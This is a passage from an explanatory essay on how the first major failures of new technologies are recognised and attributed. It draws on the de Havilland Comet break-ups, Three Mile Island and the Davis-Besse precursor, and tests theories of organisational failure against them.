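# How the first major failure of a new technology is recognised and attributed

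## What recognising and attributing a failure involves

The first major failure of a new technology is the first accident or loss serious enough to raise doubts about the technology itself. People have to recognise that the technology failed, rather than blame bad weather, bad luck or an attack. They then have to attribute the failure to a cause, and perhaps to a person, a company or a design. In aviation, nuclear power and automated trading, either step has sometimes taken years.

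The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows how uneven the recognition and attribution of failures can be. On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry took 24 days to conclude that the airframe had failed under too much stress, either because of severe gusts or because the pilot had over-controlled the aircraft or lost control of it. A second Comet broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, in good weather, and a third near Naples on 8 April. Metal fatigue (the weakening of a material under repeated loads) in the wall of the pressurised cabin became the official explanation for these two accidents only in 1955, with the British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP*.

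Nobody has established that fatigue caused the Calcutta accident too. The British court saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian finding. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history of the three accidents by the US aviation regulator, the official cause at Calcutta has always been the storm. The contrast with the other accidents is therefore one of speed rather than correctness, since investigators took longer when no familiar explanation fitted.

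### From noticing to acceptance

Recognising and attributing a failure involves five steps, which people tend to treat as one. People have to notice that something went wrong, class it as a failure of the technology, find a cause, and assign responsibility. Those with something to lose then have to accept the result.

A technology's failure is easier to notice when an airliner crashes than when a patient is injured in a hospital. In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her skin after treatment on a Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. The stripes were plainly visible, but nobody attributed them to the machine, and the treatments continued. The machine had been modified only three months earlier in response to an overdose at another site. Even so, Leveson and Turner (1993) recount in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*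 that nobody acknowledged a malfunction at Yakima until later accidents were understood.

Legal scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe a similar sequence for ordinary grievances in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*: naming (seeing that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone at fault for it) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). Their example is shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers stopped taking it for granted. Most injuries never get past these early stages, so no court or official hears of them. The scheme has no separate step for finding a technical cause, because the people it describes go more or less straight from seeing an injury to blaming someone.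 When nobody yet fully understands a machine, finding the cause can take a great deal of the time.

Climate science does keep that step apart. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines detection as demonstrating that something has changed in a statistical sense, without giving a reason. Attribution then weighs the contributions of several possible causes, and it requires that detection has come first. Accident inquiries often don't keep to that order. At Calcutta the court had a cause within a month, and since the cause was a storm, there was little pressure to ask whether the aircraft was at fault. (The Indian court did recommend a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first.)

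Legislators have begun to separate recognition from attribution in rules for AI. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, so it cannot wait until it knows the cause. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later evaluation of the causes.

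Acceptance is the least predictable step. In the Comet hearings of autumn 1954, the manufacturer, de Havilland, accepted fatigue as the cause, though it might have been expected to hold out longest. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, accepted it too. Two other witnesses had doubts. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who had worked mainly on propellers with blades of compressed wood, blamed weakness in the cabin's glued joints, but the court rejected that explanation. Walter Tye was chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, the body that recommended aircraft for their certificates of airworthiness. He agreed that the cabin had burst but was not entirely satisfied that fatigue was the cause. The court noted that Tye would also have to advise on the Comet's next certificate, which makes his caution understandable.

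### Two measures of delay

Two intervals, both measured from the event, make cases comparable. *Time to recognition* ends when those with the power to act accept the event as a failure of the technology. *Time to an accepted cause* ends when the official investigators and most independent experts agree on an explanation.

For the Comet, a reasonable date for recognition is 12 April 1954, when the government told Parliament that it had withdrawn the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. BOAC had suspended its flights straight after Elba, but as a precaution. The certificate stayed valid, and passengers were flying again on 23 March. If the cause is treated as accepted when the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report was signed on 1 February 1955, recognition took 92 days from Elba and an accepted cause took 387. Counting from Calcutta, the figures are 345 and 640 days. Both counts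 should be given because it is uncertain whether Calcutta was a failure of the technology.

Choosing the end date also takes judgement. On 5 March 1954 the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, wrote that a sufficiently severe gust would account for the Calcutta crash completely, but that it could not rule out "some other cause which was possibly common to both disasters". The Board had come close to recognising a common cause, yet it saw no justification for special restrictions and recommended that the Comet return to normal service once the current modifications had been fitted and flight-tested. Dating recognition by when experts suspected a common cause gives a shorter interval than dating it by when the authorities acted. The later date is more useful for most purposes, because suspicion alone does not stop people flying in the aircraft.

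### Cause and responsibility

The cause of a failure explains what happened. Responsibility for it depends on what someone ought to have known or done at the time, so the two have to be established separately.

The 1955 court ruled on cause and blame separately. It found that structural failure of the pressure cabin, brought about by fatigue, caused the Elba accident. It also found that no party's wrongful act, default or negligence was to blame, because de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. The clearest example is the treatment of some small cracks that appeared during manufacture. Workers drilled a tiny hole at the end of each crack to stop it spreading, which was a normal method and would have been right if the stresses there had been as low as the company believed. The stresses were higher, so the court judged the treatment inappropriate. But it did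 not blame de Havilland for not knowing the true stresses, and so it held that the company was not responsible.

A design fault need not be anyone's fault. Operator error, an explanation that places the cause in the actions of the people running the system, can also be mistaken for blame. When the Indian court listed over-controlling by the pilot as one of two possible causes, it was describing a sequence of forces on an airframe, but a newspaper reader would very likely have taken it as a verdict on the pilot. This is one reason for no-blame investigations, whose stated purpose is to prevent recurrence and which leave fault and liability to the courts.

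### Why first failures are hard

The IPCC counts a change in climate as detected when chance variation is unlikely to have produced it, for example with a probability below 10%. This test requires a record from which to estimate chance variation, and a new technology has hardly any. The FAA lists no precursor events for the Comet airliner, meaning no earlier, milder accidents with the same fault.

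Operating experience is also short, so a smooth record can mislead. In July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, against a planned life of around 10,000. A fault that develops with age can't appear while the whole fleet is young. Because the aircraft are all of a similar age, several may then become dangerous within months of one another.

Meanwhile, familiar explanations are available, and they persist partly because they are often true. Storms and pilot error had both brought down aircraft before 1953. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a pattern common to aviation, industrial processes, transport and medicine, in which stakeholders respond to a failure by claiming that unreliable individuals undermined a system that otherwise worked as designed.

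The last difficulty is that the people who understand a new system best are usually the ones who built it. The committee that reviewed the Comet after the Elba crash drew its members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. Constructors, operators and aviation insurers each held four of the Board's 18 seats. The court found no bad faith, but a committee chosen for its knowledge of a design will tend to share the designers' beliefs, including those about which parts are safe. The Comet committee finished its work still thinking that fire was the most likely cause of the crash.

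### How much one crash should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Start with the odds, before any crash, that a new airliner has a hidden design fault. Say they are 1 to 9: of ten such designs, one has a fault and nine do not. Then ask how much likelier the evidence is if the fault exists than if it doesn't. That figure is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is to multiply by it:

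new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the fault exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

Violent storms can destroy sound aircraft too, so a crash in a storm is only slightly more likely with the fault than without it, say by a factor of 1.5. The odds of a fault then rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or 1:6, which is a probability of about 14%. If a similar aircraft then breaks up in clear weather, which sound aircraft hardly ever do, the factor might be 20. The odds rise to 20:6, a probability of about 77%.

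Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the two crashes are independent given the hypothesis: once we fix whether the fault exists, knowing about one crash makes the other neither more nor less likely. This assumption may not hold for the two Comets lost in 1954, which had both just taken off from Rome. If something done to aircraft on the ground there could have destroyed one, it could have destroyed both, and the second loss would then be weaker evidence of the fault than an independent crash.

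The clear-weather crash alone raises the probability to 69%, and the storm crash adds only eight points, so it was not foolish to blame the storm in May 1953. The starting odds also matter a great deal. An engineer who has watched the design pass its tests might start at 1 to 99, and the same two crashes would raise that engineer's estimate to only about 23%. People who start from different odds can therefore honestly disagree about whether to ground the fleet, even with the same evidence.

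The chance that a fault exists also differs from the chance that it caused a particular crash. If the fault makes storm crashes 1.5 times as frequent, two of every three storm crashes involving faulty aircraft would have happened anyway. So even someone certain that the fault exists should put the chance that it caused the storm crash at one in three. A court could therefore reasonably attribute the Elba crash to fatigue and still attribute the Calcutta crash to the weather.

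Investigators can raise a likelihood ratio by ruling out rival explanations. Tye made this point in evidence, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation court adopted his answer as its own approach. Tests on a Comet cabin had shown that fatigue was possible, but in Tye's view not necessarily probable. He said that if you then become completely confident that you have eliminated every other cause, "the possible fatigue rises to the most probable cause". In the invented example, suppose investigators exclude half of the ways in which a sound aircraft might break up in clear weather. The ratio of 20 nearly doubles, and the probability rises from 77% to about 87%. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can eliminate a cause that nobody has thought of, and with a new technology there may be several such causes.

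### What selected cases can and cannot show

The Comet, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the market crashes of 1987 and 2010 are worth comparing because each put a technology in question, left a substantial record, and had an explanation that was late or disputed. Choosing cases for that last reason biases the sample. Few historians study a failure that engineers understood within a week and fixed within a month, and none can study one that nobody ever recognised. A collection of famous cases will therefore make delay look more normal than it is, while also leaving out the longest delays.

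It also makes explanations of delay hard to trust. Say there were 50 first failures, 40 of which investigators explained within weeks while the other ten took years. If the manufacturer controlled the evidence in eight of the slow ten and 32 of the quick 40, the share is 80% in both groups, so the manufacturer's control doesn't explain the delay. Someone who read only the ten slow cases couldn't tell that the share was the same in the quick ones. Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that this problem affects real research. When Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed every time.

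The criticism has limits. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that disputes about such bias can stall because people disagree about the right frame of comparison. That frame depends on the question. Working out how long recognition usually takes would require comparing all first failures, and nobody has a list of those. Slow cases are the ones to study to learn what finally changed the minds of people who had been mistaken, and a single well-documented case can show that a given kind of delay is possible and how it came about.

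A failure can usually be called the first only after others have followed. The FAA counts the Calcutta accident of May 1953 as the first of three structural break-ups, although its official cause is a storm. It also treats the Comet accidents as precursors to fuselage fatigue accidents that came years later.

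## Theories of why early failures are misread, tested on Three Mile Island

Sociologists and safety engineers have proposed several explanations for why organisations misread a technology's early failures. The 28 March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania is a good case for comparing them because investigators took sworn evidence from most of the people involved and published it within about a year. J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

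Three Mile Island is a fairer test of some theories than of others. Barry Turner published his theory before the accident, so the accident could have contradicted it. Charles Perrow based his theory largely on Three Mile Island, which therefore can't count as independent support for it.

### Five accounts

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the coal tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan, the train that hit a road transporter at Hixon, and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre. Features common to the disasters included rigid beliefs inside institutions, complaints from outsiders that officials neglected, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one. Three years before the Aberfan slide killed 144 people, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal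 Board about slurry being tipped above the school.

Turner called the period in which such signs pile up "incubation", a term that *Disaster Incubation* traces to his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). The Brazilian teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* reproduce his definition, in which a disaster follows the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. Some people know more about the risk than others, so the disaster surprises them much less. If Turner is right, investigators should find that people in different organisations had each written down part of the problem, but that nobody had put the parts together.

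Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a paper for the official inquiry into Three Mile Island and then a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). His theory concerns two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that there is hardly time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while mistakes in a university rarely hurt anyone because the system, though complex, is loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that small failures, each harmless on its own, would sooner or later combine in a way that its operators couldn't follow.

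Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, though he thought they were rare. He also thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding connections. The theory's distinctive prediction is that good management won't prevent these accidents. So many combinations of failures are possible that the one that causes an accident will usually be new, and past warnings won't help much.

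Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage, judged it tolerable, and accepted more of it on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, and that the damage came to count as normal in the formal reviews. Turner describes warnings scattered among organisations, whereas in Vaughan's case the people in charge had the information and had got used to it. Her theory predicts a record of the same anomaly recurring and people tolerating more of it each time.

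All three theories allow that somebody could have foreseen the failure, or at least that it came from a flaw in how people had organised things. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, denies that every failure implies an error that was foreseeable in principle. His case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large piece of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. An engineer he quotes said that until cracking starts, it is practically impossible to tell whether it will start tomorrow or in 20 years. Downer calls a failure an "epistemic accident" when it happens because a belief was false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. His later introduction to the idea, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2018), opens with the words of a shipping executive who had relied on expert advice and thought the *Titanic* unsinkable.

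The argument comes from the sociology of scientific knowledge. *737-Cabriolet*, another of Downer's articles on the Aloha flight, rejects the assumption that technological knowledge is objectively knowable. One can doubt that and still accept Downer's more modest claim in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models have limits, so undetectable errors can survive even a rigorous assessment. Epistemic accidents should be more common in innovative designs, and they should recur until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind them. Above all, investigators should find no earlier warning that a competent person ought to have acted on.

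The fifth account is about inquiries. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, pointed out that every event has earlier events behind it, so a search for causes has no natural end. He argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that a "pragmatic stop-rule" ends the search. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), he wrote that people stop when they run out of information, reach something abnormal and familiar enough to pass as an explanation, or reach something they know how to fix. Someone looking for a culprit stops at a person who had control of his own actions. Rasmussen observed elsewhere that the "root cause" is then typically an error by a pilot, a process operator or a train driver.

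Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, made a related point with the phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", which Reiman and Rollenhagen use to describe how an investigator's assumptions affect the findings. Investigators whose manual sorts causes into people, technology and organisation will find causes of those kinds. If Rasmussen and Hollnagel are right, inquiries with different purposes will name different causes for the same accident, even when they agree on the facts.

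### The relief valve and the light

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for less than three months at the time of the accident. Metropolitan Edison ran it, and Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor. In this type of reactor, the water that cools the core is kept under enough pressure to stay liquid at about 600°F (315°C). A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high and should close again when it falls. No instrument measured how much water was in the reactor itself, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser.

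Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, probably because of work on a blocked filter. With less heat carried away, pressure in the reactor rose. The relief valve opened after three seconds, and the reactor shut itself down after eight. So far everything had worked as designed. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and water and steam escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

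A light on the control panel was lit while the valve's electrical actuator had power. When the control system cut the power, the light went out and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, and nothing in front of the operators showed the valve's actual position. Metropolitan Edison had added the light as a fix after the valve failed open at the same plant a year earlier, which makes it the best example in the record of Perrow's remark about safety devices.

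The leak then made the main gauge misleading too. As water escaped from the top of the pressuriser, the pressure dropped until water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge therefore showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically after two minutes, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators' training had stressed never letting the pressuriser fill completely, so they shut one pump off and cut the other back to a small fraction of its flow. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the reactor's coolant escaped.

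Over 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Two valves left shut after a test two days earlier also blocked the backup supply to the steam generators until an operator noticed after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the closed valves added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome. Perrow counted four separate failures in the first 13 seconds. He wrote that the operators had two plausible readings, an unlit indicator light and a high water level, and that both were misleading.

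Other readings correctly suggested that the relief valve was open. The pipe downstream of it reached 285°F, and a written procedure listed anything over 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the temperature because that valve, or one next to it, had been leaking slightly and the pipe often ran close to 200°F anyway. Another procedure required them to close a backup valve, called the block valve, once the pipe passed 130°F, but they had been running the plant with the pipe hotter than that.

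This is close to what Vaughan describes, except that the shuttle engineers argued their anomaly through formal reviews, while the crews at Three Mile Island seem simply to have got used to a hot pipe. In both cases the anomaly became less useful as evidence. A hot pipe would ordinarily be strong evidence of an open valve, but if the pipe is also hot when the valve is shut, the reading hardly shows whether it is open.

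A supervisor who came in at about 6 a.m. suspected the valve, and operators closed the block valve at 6.22. This counts somewhat against Perrow, because a newcomer with the same instruments fairly quickly made sense of a situation that had baffled the crew for two hours.

By then much of the core had been uncovered, and radiation alarms followed. The company declared an emergency shortly before 7 a.m. That morning technicians measured temperatures in the core directly, and some sensors showed more than 2,000°F. Others gave implausibly low readings, so the engineer in charge of the instruments distrusted the whole set. The overheated fuel rods had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which burned inside the containment building at 1.50 p.m. People in the control room heard a thud and attributed it to a ventilation damper. They dismissed the recorded jump in pressure, to 28 pounds per square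 inch, as a probable instrument fault.

Turner's "rigidities in institutional beliefs" describe these episodes reasonably well, but explaining them may not require a theory of organisations. Someone who starts out nearly certain that the core is sound will doubt a thermometer before doubting the core, and the thermometers were giving inconsistent readings. The plant released little radiation, and the average dose to the two million people living nearby was about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray.

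### Davis-Besse and the unanswered memos

Almost the same sequence had occurred 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a false signal disrupted the feedwater supply at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, near Toledo, Ohio. The relief valve opened and stuck. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officially recorded the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The pressuriser level rose and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island later would. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9% power and was not damaged.

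The Davis-Besse incident was a very close precursor to Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox's relief valves had stuck open several times before, but the useful information from Davis-Besse was what the operators had done with the pumps.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, saw this and wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977, proposing guidance for customers on when to leave the emergency pumps running. One replied that the operators in Ohio had responded correctly, given their training. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, raised the problem again on 9 February 1978. He warned the head of licensing that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and called it "a very serious matter".

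Dunn also proposed a rule. Operators should not cut back the high-pressure pumps unless one of two conditions held:

- the low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high-pressure ones could, steadily, for ten minutes; or
- the reactor had returned to its normal pressure, with its temperature at or below normal.

Neither condition in Dunn's rule was met when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water pumps. If they had known and followed the rule, they would have kept the pumps running. The Kemeny Commission found that the accident would have remained a minor incident if the emergency water supply had not been interrupted.

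Ten people received copies of Dunn's memo. In August 1978 another manager reasonably asked whether following the rule might overfill and damage the system. The question was still unresolved on 28 March 1979, more than 13 months after the memo, and the company had sent its customers nothing.

Others had also recognised parts of the problem. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out on paper that the pressuriser level could mislead operators during a small leak, and Babcock & Wilcox had his analysis from the spring of 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had worried about Davis-Besse for months before he took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident. By July newspapers were reporting that the manufacturer's own analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less severe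 if they had been sent out in time. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* is a staff reply to questions those articles raised within the agency.

Turner's theory fits Three Mile Island very well, and it has the advantage of predating the accident. It needs one amendment, because these warnings were read. Engineers wrote them, managers received them, and at least one manager asked a sensible question about them. They stalled because neither the department that analysed accidents nor the department that dealt with operating plants was clearly responsible for deciding what to tell customers.

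The memos are a problem for Perrow's theory because the combination of failures wasn't new, and someone had already written down the remedy in two numbered conditions. They are a bigger problem for Downer's theory, at least as an explanation of this accident. The operators mistakenly believed, in good faith, that a high pressuriser level meant plenty of water. But an epistemic accident also requires experts to have had good grounds for the belief, and the company's own expert had rejected it.

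Dunn's memo shows that the accident was foreseeable, but it is much weaker evidence of how easy it would have been to pick out this warning at the time. Engineers at a reactor manufacturer write a great many memos, and nobody has counted how many others described a serious matter that came to nothing. Ignoring Dunn's for a year looks like ordinary backlog if there were two hundred others, but like negligence if there were three.

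### How the Kemeny Commission divided responsibility

In April 1979, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The accepted cause can reasonably be dated to the commission's report on 30 October, 216 days after the accident. According to *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, a news report from the American Institute of Physics, the Commission traced the accident mainly to "people-related problems and not equipment problems".

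That phrase sounds like operator error, and the Commission meant a good deal more by it. It found that the operators' actions were the main factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It then asked why they had acted as they did, and named poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. For those it held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible. It gave no percentages, but the shares are fairly clear:

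| Party | What the Commission held against it |
|---|---|
| Operators | Cutting back the emergency pumps; missing the open valve |
| Metropolitan Edison | Inadequate training and procedures; weak management of the plant |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Failing to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse |
| NRC | Attending to licensing and large pipe breaks more than to small leaks and operating experience |

The Commission aimed its harshest recommendations at the NRC. It wanted to replace the agency's five-member leadership with a single administrator, which Carter declined to do.

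The Commission also concluded that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". It blamed faults that people could correct. Perrow too thought such accidents inevitable, but in his view correcting those faults would leave the system's complexity and tight coupling unchanged.

Rasmussen's account fits the aftermath well. The manufacturer stressed the operators' mistakes. The plant's owners sued the manufacturer for failing to warn them and settled in January 1983 for a rebate on future services. Each side stopped tracing the causes at a point that left the other responsible. The Commission, whose job was to prevent another accident, went further back and stopped at training, procedures and the regulator, all of which somebody could change. When the NRC later catalogued accident precursors, it wrote in the entry for Davis-Besse that serious damage would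 require "operator error in failing to close" the block valve. An analyst working through sequences of equipment failures had to include the operator somewhere, and closing the valve was the obvious step at which to do so.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the Commission had stopped too soon. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he accused it of writing carefully to avoid clear answers, and noted that both parties in Congress had praised the report and that the nuclear industry was relieved. The accusation is unfair about the causes of the accident, since the report is blunt about the NRC. It is stronger about the future of nuclear power, because the Commission did not decide whether the technology was too dangerous to continue, and its members could not agree on a moratorium on new plants.

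### What was inside the reactor

People argued about the causes in 1979, but nobody knew what had happened to the core. It was in a sealed steel vessel inside a building too radioactive for ordinary work, so analysts had to infer the damage from temperature records, the amount of hydrogen and the radioactive material in the water. In January 1980, an inquiry for the NRC led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin reported that a substantial amount of fuel would have begun to melt if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes.

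In fact, about half the core had already melted. In July 1982 engineers lowered a small camera into the vessel through a control rod opening and found a hole about five feet (1.5 metres) deep where the top of the core should have been, with a bed of rubble below it. Sonar measurements the next year put the empty space at roughly a quarter of the core's original volume. In February 1985 a camera reached the bottom of the vessel and showed solidified debris, and drilling in 1986 brought up samples of a once-molten mass. Later estimates were that close to 20 tonnes of fuel and other material had run down to the bottom. Workers finished removing most of the fuel in January 1990. They then cut steel samples from the vessel, which showed that one patch had reached about 1,100°C.

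It took a few hours to recognise the accident, seven months to agree on a cause, and between three and seven years to learn how bad it had been. The last delay needs little theory to explain it, because people couldn't look inside the reactor. The cameras and samples are nevertheless Downer's best evidence from Three Mile Island. Many engineers had expected a large mass of molten fuel to melt through the vessel, but this one didn't. Their belief about this untested situation was well founded but wrong. It caused no accident because it erred on the side of caution.

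### Replies to Perrow

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began studying what they called high-reliability organisations: aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These had the features Perrow thought dangerous but had remarkably few serious accidents.

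The researchers credited habits that an organisation can learn. Crews trained constantly, kept spare people and equipment, and reported small mistakes without fear. During busy periods on a carrier, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Perrow had argued in his book that complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, tight coupling requires obedience to a central plan, and no organisation can have both. The carriers seemed to switch between the two as conditions changed.

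The weakness of the research is that it covers only organisations with good records, the kind of selection that Geddes criticised in comparative politics. Carriers also launch and recover aircraft every day at sea, so their crews get far more practice at their hardest task than a reactor crew gets at handling a stuck valve. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tried both theories on the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability view to do better and concluded that Perrow's did. (One of his cases is a bear that climbed a fence at a base in Minnesota during the Cuban missile crisis. A wrongly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors.)

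Three Mile Island partly supports both sides. The Davis-Besse operators worked out in 20 minutes what took more than two hours in Pennsylvania, so this kind of confusion varies with the crew and the circumstances. An organisation with the carriers' habits would presumably also have answered Dunn. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued along these lines in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that management failures explain the accident better than complexity does. But the misleading light and the misleading level still need explaining, and Perrow's theory helps explain them more than Hopkins allowed.

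Another criticism is that Perrow's theory cannot be refuted. He supplied no scale for complexity or coupling and placed each industry by judgement. If a complex plant runs safely for decades, a defender of the theory can say that its accident has not happened yet. If a serious accident turns out to have a simple cause, it no longer counts as a normal accident, which is how Perrow treated the loss of Challenger. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe more generally that an accident appears to prove a model of safety wrong until someone explains it in hindsight as fitting an existing way of thinking. This applies to Turner and Vaughan as much as to Perrow.

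Predicted accident rates would help to test Perrow's theory against his critics' view, but Perrow never committed himself to one. Suppose, with invented rates, that he expected one core melt in every 1,000 years of reactor operation and his critics expected one in every 10,000. American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979. The chance of at least one melt in that time is 39% at Perrow's supposed rate and 5% at his critics', so Three Mile Island would favour Perrow by about eight to one. Those plants have since run for 4,000 reactor-years or more without another melt. The chance of that is about 2% at Perrow's supposed rate and 67% at his critics', which would favour the critics by about 37 to one. Reforms after the accident may have lowered the rate, but that would also fit the critics' view that organisations can learn to run such plants safely.

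## Wreckage and full-scale tests: the Comet airliner

Nobody survived the three Comet break-ups to describe what they had seen and thought, as the operators at Three Mile Island could. Investigators had to work from wreckage, much of it on the seabed, and from tests on aircraft that had not crashed. They took about eight months to establish how one of the three had broken up, partly because de Havilland already had a test result that seemed to rule out the real cause.

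### Two crashes on take-off

The first two serious Comet accidents happened on the runway, and investigators blamed the pilots for both. On 26 October 1952, less than six months after the aircraft entered passenger service, a BOAC Comet failed to climb away from Rome on a dark, wet night. The captain felt it shudder, decided that the engines were short of thrust and closed the throttles. The Comet hit a mound of earth and lost its main wheels, and two passengers were slightly injured. The official verdict, reprinted in Flight Safety Australia's *Excerpt from the original Aviation Safety Digest Number 1, 1953*, was an "error of judgment by the captain", who had not realised how high the nose was.

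Other facts in the same account could support a different explanation. A Comet normally left the ground with its nose about 6° up. De Havilland's take-off tests showed that at 9° the wing partly stalled, losing lift and creating enough drag to slow the aircraft's acceleration. An error of three degrees could therefore spoil a take-off, and the captain had no visible horizon to help him judge the angle.

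On 3 March 1953 a Comet on a delivery flight ran off the end of the runway at Karachi and burned, killing all 11 people on board. The Pakistani inquiry found that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and added that the pilot had little experience of Comets and had chosen to take off at night at maximum weight. The Australian Department of Civil Aviation summarised that finding in its *Aviation Safety Digest No 2* (1953) and asked whether two such similar accidents meant that the Comet got into dangerous attitudes too easily. Hydraulic power moved the control surfaces, so the pilot could feel little of the air's force on them through the stick.

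De Havilland changed the wing by fitting a drooped leading edge, according to Australian Aviation's *Profile* of the aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an investigation had found a flaw in the wing's configuration. Meanwhile, BOAC had moved Harry Foote, the captain at Rome, from jets to the propeller-driven Avro York. In Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise*, a later look at the Rome accident, Peter Duffey, who had been first officer on the aircraft's previous flight, argues that the design was at fault. He points out that the aircraft's artificial horizon had no markings to show how far the nose was up. Duffey was defending a colleague nearly 70 years later, but the change to the wing supports his argument. It doesn't entirely clear Foote, since other crews had managed to take off in the same type.

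### The storm at Calcutta

The Indian court that blamed the storm for the Calcutta break-up also recommended that de Havilland consider giving the pilot more "feel" through the controls. By the summer of 1953, people looking into three separate accidents had some reason to suspect the same weakness in the controls. The weakness was real, but Turner would have called it a decoy, because it had nothing to do with the cabin.

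The storm and the aircraft's low altitude are both reasons to doubt that fatigue destroyed the Calcutta aircraft. It was climbing to 7,500 feet, where the pressure inside a cabin can exceed the pressure outside by at most about 3.6 pounds per square inch. The difference in a Comet at cruising height was 8.25 pounds per square inch, more than twice as much, so a crack that would burst open there might well have held at 7,500 feet.

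Duffey suspects the tail instead. He says the first piece in the trail of wreckage was a tailplane, and that he had seen mechanics at Heathrow replacing tailplanes because of early cracking. But engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research centre at Farnborough, tested a Comet's tailplane in 1954 and found it structurally sound. The official cause of the Calcutta crash has never changed, but the Science Museum's catalogue entry for a piece of the Elba aircraft, *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, describes that aircraft as the second Comet to crash from metal fatigue, which presumably makes Calcutta the first.

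### Elba, and repairs without a diagnosis

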